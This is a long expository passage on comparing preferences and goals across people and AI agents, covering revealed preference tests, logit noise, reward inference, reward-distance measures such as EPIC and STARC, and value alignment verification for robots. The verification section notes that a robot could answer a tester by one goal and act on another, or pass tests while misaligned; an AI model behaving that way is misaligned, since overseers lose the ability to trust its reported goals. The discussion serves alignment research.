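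The figure of 131 is sensitive to error. A person can look different from herself if her later choices expose an inconsistency that her earlier ones didn't. To see how often this happens, Castillo and Freer took an experiment at Berkeley in which each participant made 50 choices, and compared random samples of 25 choices with the full set. When they required differences between people to exceed the 95th percentile of these changes, the number of groups fell from 131 to 35. With two other measures of inconsistency, it fell to 17 and to 5. So there is good evidence that people's attitudes to risk differ, but the number of distinct preferences is very uncertain. Being in the same group is also not evidence that people agree, because someone whose choices conflict with nobody's can go into any group.

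### Why passing is weak evidence

If two people both chose the best they could afford, failing the pooled test shows that their preferences differ. Passing shows much less, because random choices can pass too. If Ann and Bob had each spent their €10 on a random combination of plums and figs, Bob could have afforded Ann's basket one time in three, and Ann could have afforded Bob's one time in three. The pair fails only when both happen, so they would have passed eight times out of nine.

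The test becomes weaker still with more goods. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that for a fixed number of purchases, the share of all possible behaviour that violates GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. For Ann and Bob to clash, each must be able to afford the other's basket. But at least one of them faces higher prices relative to their budget, averaged over all goods. That person can afford the other's basket only if it leans towards goods that are cheap for them. A random basket of two goods often does, but a random basket of 24 goods nearly always spreads the money too evenly.

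They also ran simulations with price differences like those in the grocery purchases of 2,100 Denver households. With ten purchases of nine goods, more than 90% of random behaviour passed the test. Two people who each made five purchases at random would therefore usually appear to share a preference. Adding purchases helps only slowly. With 50 purchases, 95% of random behaviour still passed when there were 20 goods.

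An investigator can make the test more demanding by assuming more. For example, she could divide 24 goods into six groups of four and assume that preferences within a group, such as dairy products, don't depend on what else is in the basket. In Crawford and Tian's simulations with ten purchases, this reduces the share of random behaviour that passes from over 99.9% to at most 7%. But a failure might then mean that the assumption is wrong. Two people with identical tastes could fail because both like cream only with strawberries.

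*How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?* (Beatty and Crawford, 2011) deals with the problem by scoring a theory's success. In the simplest version, due to the economist Reinhard Selten, the score is the share of people who pass the test minus the share of possible behaviour that would pass it. If 90% of pairs passed at Ann's and Bob's markets, the score would be about 0.01, because about 89% of possible behaviour would pass there. We would learn almost nothing about the pairs' tastes from the high pass rate.

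Another way to show the limits of a pass is to report the full range of disagreement that the purchases allow. Surana (2025), in *How different are we?*, measures this disagreement by the Kendall distance between two people's rankings. Take Ann's basket, Bob's basket and a third basket of 7 plums and 2 figs. Anyone who likes plums will rank the third basket above Bob's, so Ann and Bob can't disagree about that pair. They certainly disagree about Ann's and Bob's baskets, because each prefers their own. Bob prefers the third basket to his own and his own to Ann's, so he must also prefer the third to Ann's. Ann's purchase doesn't reveal how she ranks those two. Ann and Bob therefore disagree on one or both of the two pairs where disagreement is possible, so their distance as a share of those pairs is between 0.5 and 1.

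The lower limit is the closest two people's preferences could be, and the upper limit is the furthest apart they could be. The pooled test checks only whether the lower limit could be zero. Surana calculated both limits for households in a long-running American survey and used them to group people with similar preferences. These groups predicted purchases better than groups based on observable traits did.

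### Noise that looks like taste

GARP treats every choice as deliberate, but people slip, hesitate and answer the same question differently on different days. A random utility model allows for this by adding random noise to each option's utility and assuming that the agent picks whichever total is highest. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve, the extreme-value distribution, and is independent across options, the probability of choosing A over B is given by the logit formula:

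P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*μ*(*V*(A) − *V*(B))))

*V* is utility without the noise, and the scale *μ* is larger when there is less noise. At *μ* = 0 the agent is equally likely to pick either of two options, and as *μ* grows, the probability that she picks the better one approaches 1. With more than two options, the probability of choosing each one is its exp(*μV*) divided by the sum of exp(*μV*) over all the options.

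Researchers usually build *V* from the attributes of the options, such as *b*₁ × stars + *b*₂ × minutes' walk for restaurants. But *μ* multiplies both coefficients, so choices can reveal only the products *μb*₁ and *μb*₂. Doubling the coefficients and halving *μ* leaves every choice probability the same. Choices can still reveal the ratio *b*₁/*b*₂, because *μ* cancels when one product is divided by the other.

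Suppose Nina and Omar have exactly the same tastes in restaurants, but Omar answers questions about them while watching football:

| | Nina | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| True utility of one star | 1 | 1 |
| True utility of one minute's walk | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Scale *μ* | 2 | 0.5 |
| Estimated coefficient for stars | 2 | 0.5 |
| Estimated coefficient for walking | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| Minutes they would walk for one more star | 10 | 10 |

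Nina and the other agent would make the same trade, walking ten more minutes for one more star. Someone who compared their estimated coefficients would wrongly conclude that Nina cares four times as much about both food and walking.

Percentage agreement can also be misleading. When two restaurants are equally distant but one is rated a star higher, Nina picks the higher-rated one 88% of the time and Omar picks it 62% of the time. If their noise is independent, their answers match on 59% of such questions. Omar gives the same answer only 53% of the time when asked the same question twice, so he agrees with Nina more often than with himself. Interpreting an agreement rate between two people therefore requires knowing how often each gives the same answer twice.

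Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere explained the problem to marketing researchers in 1993 and proposed a remedy. The investigator fits a separate model to each person or group, then a joint model that gives both the same coefficients but lets their scales differ. If the separate models fit significantly better, the tastes differ. If they don't, she can test whether the scales differ. With *K* attributes, the separate models have 2*K* coefficients and the joint model has *K* + 1 parameters. With only one attribute, both numbers are 2, so the test cannot distinguish a weak taste for stars from a strong but noisy one. Comparing ratios of coefficients, such as minutes per star, is a simpler way to remove the scale, but a ratio becomes unreliable when the coefficient in its denominator is close to zero.

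Unlike GARP, the logit model seems to reveal how strongly people prefer one thing to another. It measures the utility gap between two options in units of a person's own noise, so a large gap for Nina is large relative to her noise. Two people don't share this unit any more than they share the arbitrary units of their utility functions.

### Beliefs that look like taste

Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, and choices depend only on the products. For example, two people might be deciding what to wear, what to carry and whether to hold a picnic. The first thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. The second thinks the chance is 20%, but everything that happens in the rain, good or bad, matters four times as much to her as to the first person, while dry-weather outcomes matter equally to both. The first person's weights for rain and dry weather are 0.5 and 0.5. The second person's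 are 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Each person gives rain and dry weather equal weight, so both will make the same choice from any set of plans.

Watching the two agents for longer can't separate their beliefs from their preferences, however varied the plans they choose between. The investigator has to learn about their beliefs in some other way. She could ask them, show both the same weather forecast, or assume that the stakes are the same whatever the weather. Researchers who compare people with language models face the same difficulty, and some elicit the model's beliefs separately.

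### Goals and errors

In the logit model, agents err at random. People also make the same mistakes repeatedly, and an investigator who assumes random noise will interpret a repeated mistake as a preference. To avoid this, she would have to work out both what someone wants and what mistakes they tend to make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both.

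An agent can be described by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function is a utility function over the steps of a task. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). Even in the easiest case, where the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, any reward function fits, because some planner turns it into the observed behaviour.

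Suppose Omar orders a burger every Friday. He may like burgers best, or he may prefer salad but give in to temptation. He may have no preference and order burgers out of habit. He may even hate burgers and always choose what he likes least. All four explanations predict the same future orders, so his orders alone can't show which is true.

Some ambiguity about reward functions is harmless, since rescaling one leaves the preference unchanged. Other kinds disappear when the observer sees a fully rational agent in enough different situations. This kind does not disappear that way, and it is not harmless for anyone who wants to act on Omar's behalf. Whatever an assistant does, its regret is at least half the worst possible regret under some reward function that Omar's behaviour does not rule out.

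The natural response is that we should pick the simplest account, as scientists do when many theories fit the same data. It seems absurd to suppose that Omar hates burgers. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and reason as follows:

1. Every account of an agent contains a description of the agent's behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. No account can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour.
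2. Some silly accounts are barely longer than that. One is a planner that ignores all rewards and carries out the observed behaviour. Another is a perfectly greedy planner with a reward function that gives 1 point for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for everything else. A third reverses both, so that the agent minimises a reward function that penalises whatever he does.
3. A sensible account takes more space. It has to specify which of Omar's orders are mistakes, and his orders don't contain that information.
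4. For any sensible account, there is another of about the same length with the opposite reward function and a planner that pursues the opposite of what it is given.

A preference for simplicity thus favours the silly accounts over the sensible one, and it can't separate the sensible one from its mirror image. The paper acknowledges a technical gap in this argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. The result holds for "reasonable" languages, but nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely.

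An investigator can rule out most of the implausible accounts with quite modest assumptions. If people do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random, Omar's choice of burgers can't mean that he hates them or is indifferent to them. This assumption doesn't rule out the account on which everything he does is exactly what he wants, which is close to Samuelson's view of preference. To get further, the investigator has to assume something about the errors people make. Owain Evans and colleagues, in work that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, assumed that people may plan too short-sightedly or give too little weight to the future, and then inferred the size of the bias and the person's preferences together. If Omar chooses salad when he orders a day ahead and a burger when he orders at the table, an investigator using this kind of model can infer that he prefers salad and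 is prone to temptation. An investigator can also learn someone's typical errors from tasks where the goal is known, and assume that he makes similar errors elsewhere.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't dispute that this can work. They call for simple assumptions, which they describe as normative because observation can't supply them. As they note, people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share assumptions of this sort. People still disagree about how far to trust conclusions that depend on such assumptions. Omar's day-ahead order of salad shows his real preference only if we assume that his mistake is the choice he makes when hungry. Someone who thinks that people can't judge a meal until they are hungry would conclude the opposite from the same orders.

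An investigator comparing two agents must make assumptions about the errors each one makes. The same assumptions about human weakness may work well enough for both Nina and Omar, but they are much less secure when one agent is a government or a machine, whose mistakes may be nothing like an individual person's. This difficulty also arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behaviour over time.

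### Choices pooled from different people

So far the investigator has known who made each choice, but often she doesn't. To train a language model on human preferences, developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses, and the standard methods fit a single utility function to all the choices. That function is supposed to represent what people want on the whole, which can naturally be read as the average of their utilities.

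Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous choices cannot identify the ranking of options by average utility. The result holds even with only two options and two types of people, and for any model in which the probability of a choice varies continuously with the difference in utility. Others had already proved it for people who choose without noise and for the logit model.

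A pair of imaginary towns shows why. In both, people choose between X and Y according to the logit formula with *μ* = 1:

| | What people want | Share of choices for X | Average utility of X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | Everyone prefers X by 0.87 | 70% | +0.87 |
| Second town | 80% prefer X by 2, and 20% prefer Y by 10 | 70% | −0.40 |

Two towns can produce identical sets of anonymous choices between X and Y even though X has the higher average utility in the first town and Y has the higher average utility in the second. The most the minority in the second town can do is choose Y every time, so their choices don't show how strongly they prefer it.

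Shirali and colleagues explain that the standard methods recover a ranking of options by how often each one beats the alternatives. Such a ranking can favour a compromise that few people care for. In one of their examples, a third of users strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third slightly prefer a medium length. Medium summaries win the most comparisons, although they have the lowest average utility.

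The ranking can also change when nobody's preferences do. In another example, half the users give three responses utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, at 5. When people choose with little noise, the fitted function ranks the first response highest, but doubling the noise moves the second above it. Showing some options more often than others can also alter the ranking. Using preferences estimated from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys, the researchers found that this could happen for 306 of the questions.

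Even a little information about who chose what is very useful. Suppose the investigator can link two answers from the same person. In the first town, people asked the same question twice choose X both times 50% of the time. In the second town the figure is 62%, because the people who choose X once are mostly the ones who will choose it again. Shirali and colleagues use linked answers to estimate how much people's preferences vary, then correct the fitted function approximately. Recovering the average exactly requires more information, such as answers to every question from every type of person.

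Even then, methods that train a language model directly on the choices, without first estimating anyone's utilities, may have to discard data. With more than three types of people, any such method that is guaranteed to find the right answer must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. The researchers suggest estimating each type's utilities separately and averaging them, which uses all the data but requires a separate model for each type.

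Anonymity may do less harm in practice than the theorem suggests. In a test with three types of simulated users, who cared only about the length of a response, a utility function fitted to anonymous choices agreed with the true average on 89.6% of comparisons. One fitted only to choices on which all three types agreed reached 93.9%. No comparable figure exists for real people, because they differ in more ways than length preference and nobody knows their true average.

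Knowing who made each choice doesn't determine what the average should be, either. The proof assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If they aren't, each person's estimated utilities are measured in units of that person's own noise. Averaging Nina's and Omar's estimates would then give Nina four times as much weight as Omar, because she was paying attention and her choices were less noisy.

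## Comparing goals inferred from behaviour over time

A driver on the way to work makes hundreds of small choices, and each one affects which choices come next. Moving into the left lane may be weak evidence that she prefers that lane, because she may only be preparing for a turn two streets later. To compare the goals of two drivers, or of a person and a robot, an investigator has to infer what each was trying to achieve over the whole journey.

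### States, actions and rewards

Nina has a robot that is supposed to go from her front door to her garden office and stay there. The garden has six squares:

| Left path | Middle path | Right path |
|---|---|---|
| Door | Flower bed | Office |

Each square is a state. In every state the robot can take five actions: move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. A policy specifies which action the robot takes in each state. A reward function gives points for each step. Nina's gives 1 point for a step that ends at the office, −12 for one that ends on the flower bed and 0 for any other.

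Later points count for less. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.9, a point is worth 0.9 one step later, 0.81 two steps later, and so on. A robot that reaches the office and stays there therefore collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points, counted from its arrival. The path takes four steps, so it is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Crossing the flower bed takes only two steps but is worth −12 + 0.9 × 10 = −3. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total, and Nina's optimal policy is to take the path.

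Now imagine two robots that value the office as Nina does but differ from her over the flower bed. Builders sometimes close the middle of the path:

| | Points for the flower bed | Path open | Path closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | −12 | Takes the path | Stays at the door |
| Careful robot | −2 | Takes the path | Crosses the bed |
| Careless robot | 0 | Crosses the bed | Crosses the bed |

While the path is open, the careful robot does exactly what Nina wants, whichever square of the garden it is in. Nobody watching it then could tell that it would trample her flowers once the builders arrived.

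### Many goals for the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Let *R* list the reward for each state, let *P*π contain the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and let *P*ₐ contain the same probabilities for an agent that always takes action *a*. The policy is optimal if and only if

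(*P*π − *P*ₐ)(*I* − *γP*π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0 for every action *a*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and (*I* − *γP*π)⁻¹*R* gives the value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. The first bracket compares the next state under the policy with the next state under *a*. The condition means that the agent could not do better by changing its action in any state.

A reward of zero everywhere always meets this condition because it makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. In Nina's garden, if the office is worth 1 point, any penalty above 1.71 points for the flower bed also meets the condition.

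Researchers often add a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit an agent's behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell favoured simple rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, and that later methods used other principles. Such a rule is risky when comparing two agents. If Nina steered one robot by remote control and the careful robot steered itself, they would behave identically on the open path, so the rule would assign them the same reward function. The investigator would then report perfect agreement that came partly from her rule. Bayesian methods avoid this by giving a probability to each reward that fits.

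All of this assumes that the agent acts optimally or errs in a known way. Without that assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies, and the same behaviour is consistent with even more goals.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test. Let *f*(*R*) be the data that an agent with reward *R* would produce, and *g*(*R*) whatever the investigator wants to compute. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same answer:

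*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂)

How an agent behaves while a path is open is enough to predict how it will behave while the path stays open, but not what it will do when the path closes. Data from several environments can help, because behaviour in a new environment may distinguish between rewards that fit the behaviour in the others equally well.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this analysis to cases where the investigator's model of how the agent turns goals into behaviour is wrong. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends it to agents that don't discount the future at a constant rate. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses several distances between rewards. One is zero whenever two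 rewards have the same optimal policies in a given environment, so it would be zero for Nina and the careful robot while the path is open. Another ignores differences over situations that no policy can reach.

### Changes that a distance should ignore

Two reward functions can look different and still express the same goal. As with utilities, doubling all the numbers changes nothing. Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, also leaves the optimal policies alone. It adds an amount to each step that depends on where the step starts and ends:

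*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here *s* is the starting state, *a* the action, *s*′ the state where the step ends, and Φ any function that assigns a number to each state. Engineers use shaping to give a robot hints on the way to a distant goal. For example, let Φ be 1, 2 and 3 on the three path squares from left to right, 2 on the flower bed, and 0 at the door and the office. The first three steps along the path then earn bonuses of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but the last step costs 3. After discounting, these add up to

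0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.7 − 0.729 × 3 = 0

The route across the flower bed also earns a bonus of 1.8 and then loses it. In general, a robot that starts from *s* gets an extra −Φ(*s*) whichever route it takes, so its ranking of routes does not change. Any addition that isn't potential shaping will change the optimal policy for some reward in some environment.

Subtracting one reward function from another would therefore give a misleading distance, because it would count scaling and shaping as disagreement. The usual alternative was to train a robot on one reward and score its behaviour by the other. Training takes a lot of computation, and a low score may only mean that the training failed. A high score may not show that the rewards agree, since Nina would give the careful robot full marks on the open path.

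### EPIC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that needs no training and is computed in two steps.

1. Put each reward function into a canonical form that removes any shaping:
 *C*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γ* × (average reward for a step from *s*′) − (average reward for a step from *s*) − *γ* × (average reward for any step)
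2. Find the correlation *ρ* between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of steps. The distance is √((1 − *ρ*)/2).

The averages cover all actions and destinations, including destinations the agent can't reach in one step. Shaping cancels because raising Φ(*s*) by 1 lowers by 1 both the reward for every step from *s* and the average that the formula subtracts. For the step from the door to the left path, Nina's original reward is 0 and her shaped reward is 0.9, but the canonical reward is 1.83 for both.

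The second step removes scale. The distance is 1 minus the alignment score that Sourbut and colleagues use for utilities, so it is 0 for equivalent rewards and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones. If every pair of squares in Nina's garden counts equally, the careful robot's reward is at distance 0.17 from Nina's, and the careless robot's is at 0.60. A robot with the shaped version of her reward is at distance 0.

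Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret. If a robot follows the optimal policy for *R*_B, an owner with reward *R*_A loses at most

16*K* × ‖*R*_A‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − *γ*)

where ‖*R*_A‖ is the typical size of her rewards. *K* is large if the robot often takes steps to which the investigator gave little weight. The limit holds even in environments where nobody has tested the robot, as long as *K* is large enough to cover the steps taken there. But it can be very loose. For Nina and the careful robot it comes to about 24,000 points, although no policy could cost her more than 130 and the robot costs her 3 when the path closes. The theorem's main use is to show that regret disappears as the distance approaches zero.

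EPIC did well in the paper's own experiments. In one grid, two rewards had the same optimal policy when the agent moved reliably, but different ones if it might slip off a cliff. The EPIC distance between them was 0.27, while comparing behaviour only when the agent moved reliably would have shown no difference.

The researchers also compared rewards that four learning methods had inferred for steering a point through a maze. They then trained new agents on each inferred reward and scored them by the true one. In the test maze, the wall had moved:

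| Source of the reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Score in the original maze | Score in the test maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Direct reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons of trajectories | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations, reward depends on state only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations, reward depends on state and action | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

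Rewards close to the true one produced good behaviour in both mazes. The researchers also designed a reward to get a misleadingly low EPIC distance, by taking the true reward and adding a bigger prize at a spot that agents rarely visited. When the distance was calculated using steps from an agent moving at random, it was only 0.02, but agents trained on this reward scored −30.4 (higher is better, and scores vary between training runs). Using a mixture of random and expert steps, which reached more of the maze, raised the distance to 0.40.

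### STARC and the criticism of EPIC

In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) make two main criticisms of EPIC. (Gleave co-wrote both papers.) The first is that EPIC's limit on regret depends on the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when nothing the agent does makes much difference. Regret should instead be compared with the difference between the best and worst policies, because a loss of 3 points is serious if they differ by 4 and trivial if they differ by 4,000.

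They also show that two rewards can be far apart by EPIC yet rank every policy the same way. Suppose a third robot has Nina's exact rewards, except that it loses 100 points if it jumps straight from the door to the office. It can't jump, so its preferences among the things it can do are identical to hers. Yet its EPIC distance from her is 0.66, more than the careless robot's.

Gleave and colleagues included steps that are impossible in one environment because they may be possible in another. If Nina moved her office next to the front door, this robot would refuse to take the direct route. Whether the distance between its preferences and hers should be zero therefore depends on whether we are comparing them in this garden only or in any garden.

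An earlier measure, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, tried to concentrate on realistic steps. Wulfe and colleagues introduced it in 2022. It has the same form as EPIC, but takes its averages over states that the agent could reach next:

*C*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + E[*γR*(*s*′, *A*, *S*″) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S*′) − *γR*(*S*′, *A*, *S*″)]

*S*′ is a state that can follow *s*, and *S*″ is a state that can follow *s*′. The last term combines them into a step from *S*′ to *S*″, which may be impossible. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states visited in a fixed cycle. Two reward functions are zero for every possible step and differ only for impossible ones. DARD assigns them a nonzero distance, although every policy gets zero reward under both. Wulfe and colleagues didn't derive a bound on regret either.

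STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances with three steps:

1. Put each reward into a canonical form that removes shaping and also any difference that leaves the expected reward for each action unchanged. One such form is E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *S*′) − *V*(*s*) + *γV*(*S*′)], where *V* is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The average is over the states to which *a* can actually lead.
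2. Divide each canonical reward by its size, unless it is zero.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same way. The robot that dislikes jumping is therefore at distance zero from Nina. The careful robot is at a nonzero distance from her, even while the path is open, because it would rather cross the flower bed than stay at the door and she would not.

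For each environment there are positive constants *L* and *U* such that

*L* × range × distance ≤ worst-case regret ≤ *U* × range × distance

The range is the gap between the owner's best and worst policies. Worst-case regret is the most she can lose when the agent switches from one policy to another that its own reward ranks at least as high. A small distance is both necessary and sufficient for low regret, and any other distance that sets both upper and lower limits on regret must equal a STARC distance to within constant factors. Skalse and colleagues call this essentially a complete answer to how to compare rewards. But the constants in the two limits may be far apart, so an investigator who finds a distance of 0.2 still may not know how much the owner could lose.

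*STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions* tested 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for the STARC distance most similar to them. Changing how STARC measured size and distance raised its correlation to 0.87. Making one such change while keeping EPIC's canonical form lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.05.

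To provide these guarantees, STARC requires knowledge of how the environment works. Skalse and colleagues don't regard this as a serious limitation, because an investigator can estimate the canonical form by sampling steps from the environment in which she plans to use the agent. However, she may not know that environment in advance, and sampling adds error. In a simulation of a robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when it should have been 0. The estimated distance for opposite rewards was 1.71, and the order of the five rewards in the test was still correct.

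### Distances with limited data

Records of real behaviour cover few of the steps an agent might take. On a grid of 100 squares there are at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but an agent that moves one square at a time can take fewer than 400. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that EPIC becomes unreliable when the data lack many of the steps averaged in its canonical form. They also object that STARC needs the value of each state, which can take as much computing as the training STARC was meant to replace. Their distance, SRRD, adds terms to the canonical form so that more of the averages come from steps that appear in the data.

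They then used the distances to tell agents apart. They collected several sets of behaviour from each agent, inferred a reward from each set, and checked whether a reward's nearest neighbours came from the same agent. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons, and more accurate than DARD in 24. Its accuracy was 77% to 94% for rewards inferred from behaviour in a simulated drone battle, depending on the inference method, but only 60% to 63% for those inferred from hospital records. The distance between two inferred rewards therefore includes a good deal of inference error, so an investigator should first check how far apart two rewards are when both come from the same agent.

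Even an accurate distance may not predict how well an agent performs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined rewards that language models wrote for simulated robots and revised after seeing the results. On ten tasks, the EPIC distance between these rewards and the tasks' own reference rewards was 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Revising the rewards didn't bring them closer to the reference, and distance had almost no correlation with performance (−0.08 on those tasks and 0.08 on another set).

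This looks inconsistent with the maze experiment, but the distances there ranged from 0.04 to 0.78, so EPIC may distinguish good rewards from bad ones without being able to rank several fairly good ones. The reference rewards were also imperfect proxies for what people wanted. In two humanoid robot tasks, walking and crawling, nine policies earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural.

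*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores a learned reward by how similarly it and the true reward rank a set of trajectories, which are records of whole journeys. This avoids training but requires many varied trajectories. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is still learning how to get what it wants, and ranks its measures by strictness. The weakest requires only that the inferred reward leads to the correct best action, while the strongest requires the whole structure of rewards to match. Nina and the careful robot would pass the weakest measure on the open path but fail the strongest.

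### Testing for alignment without recovering the goal

Someone deciding whether to use a robot may not need to know its whole goal. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares checking a robot to designing a driving test. The tester wants a few questions that show whether any given robot would act well enough by her standards.

They define a robot as *ε*-value aligned in an environment if, from every state, its policy is worth at most *ε* less to the human than her own optimal policy:

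*V**(*s*) − *V*_robot(*s*) ≤ *ε* for every state *s*

Both values use the human's reward function. Alignment is exact when *ε* is 0. In Nina's garden, the careful robot is exactly aligned when the path is open, but only 3-aligned when the path is closed.

A rational robot always takes an action that is optimal for its own reward function. It may still depart from the human's policy even if its reward belongs to the consistent reward set, which contains every reward that makes that policy optimal, so testing for membership in the set is not enough. The set includes the reward that is zero everywhere, and a robot with that reward might do anything. It also includes rewards that produce ties. For example, a robot whose penalty for the flower bed was exactly 1.71 would be indifferent between the two routes and might take either.

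Brown and colleagues therefore use the aligned reward set, which contains only rewards whose optimal policies are all optimal for the human too. They assume that both agents' rewards are weighted sums of the same features, such as being on a flower bed or at the office. A robot's reward is then certain to be in the aligned set if, in every state, its weights make each of the human's optimal actions strictly better than each of her other actions. While Nina's path is open, this means that the robot's reward for being at the office must be positive and its penalty for the flower bed must be more than 1.71 times that reward.

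For a rational robot that shares the human's features, any of four kinds of query is enough to verify exact alignment:

- The robot's reward weights. One query is enough.
- Its reward for particular states. With *k* features, this takes at most *k* queries.
- Its values for states and actions. This takes at most *k*(*d* + 1) queries, where *d* is the largest number of states that can follow a single action.
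- Its preferences between trajectories. If the tester generates these at random, the number needed grows only logarithmically with the precision she wants.

With well-chosen trajectories, Nina needs only two questions. Would the robot rather take the path to the office or stay at the door for ever? Would it rather take the path or cross the flower bed? A rational robot that chooses the path both times is aligned while the path is open, although Nina still doesn't know whether its penalty for crossing the flower bed is 2 or 12. To find out what it would do if the path closed, she would need to ask whether it would rather cross the bed or stay at the door.

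Asking the robot which action it would take is less informative. A policy can involve chance, so a robot that answers correctly today may answer wrongly tomorrow. If a robot at the door heads for the flower bed one time in a hundred, it will give 100 right answers in a row 37% of the time. No finite number of such questions can establish exact alignment. A tester could establish it by reading the probability of every action in every state, but few real environments are small enough for that. Brown and colleagues offer several ways to choose informative states for action questions. An aligned robot always passes the resulting tests, but a misaligned one sometimes does too.

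A tester can learn much more from behaviour if she can build her own environments. Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments are enough to verify *ε*-alignment in every environment with the same states and human reward. The tester first rescales Nina's rewards so that the worst square, the flower bed, scores 0 and the best, the office, scores 1. The door and the path then each score 12/13, or about 0.92. In both test environments, a robot on one of these squares can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the office with probability *α* and to the flower bed otherwise.

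In the first environment *α* is slightly below 0.92, so a robot with Nina's goal should stay. In the second it is slightly above 0.92, so the robot should gamble. The margin on each side is *ε*(1 − *γ*)/2. With a tolerance of *ε* = 0.4 on the rescaled points, the margin is 0.02, so *α* is 0.90 in the first environment and 0.94 in the second. The careful robot values the path at only 0.67 on its own scale, so it gambles in both environments and fails.

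If a robot gives the right answer for every square in both environments, its rescaled rewards must all be within the margin of Nina's, which guarantees *ε*-alignment. Failing doesn't prove misalignment, since a robot slightly outside the margin may still be good enough. The proof divides by the gap between the robot's best and worst rewards, so it doesn't cover a robot that is indifferent to everything, which could pass by luck. Each of the two queries is large because the tester has to learn the robot's whole policy in that environment.

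A tester can generalise from a few answers because the robot is assumed to be rational. This means that the same reward function governs its answers and its actions, in the test and afterwards. The assumption doesn't rule out any behaviour by itself, since every policy is rational for a reward of zero everywhere. If a robot answers according to one goal and acts on another, or makes mistakes when it acts, Nina can't tell from its answers to her two questions what it will do in her garden. Brown and colleagues suggest allowing for small errors by testing for *ε*-alignment and leaving out questions where the two options are nearly equal.

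A robot whose reward includes features that the human left out can also pass the test. For example, it might answer both of Nina's questions correctly, because neither mentioned hedgehogs, and then leave the path to chase one. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be as complex as anything a neural network learns, that robots can sometimes detect when a feature is missing, and that the test may still be useful when the features match only approximately.

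Their driving experiments give some idea of how well such tests work when the human can't write down her reward function. A program collected preferences between pairs of simulated drives and built a test from them. When the preferences came from a simulated human with a known reward, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one needed only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

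## Comparing answers to opinion surveys

Nina's test of her robot works only if the goal behind the robot's answers also guides its actions. Opinion surveys rely on a similar assumption about people. Surveys have an advantage over records of choices because an investigator can ask any two agents the same question. But matching answers directly show only that two agents said the same thing. People sometimes hide what they want, answer differently from one interview to the next, or mean different things by the same number.

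### Answers that people think they should give

Social desirability bias, the tendency to adjust answers towards what seems respectable, can make two people appear to agree when they don't. If one neighbour welcomes immigrants and another resents them, but both tell an interviewer that immigrants are welcome, the survey will show a match.

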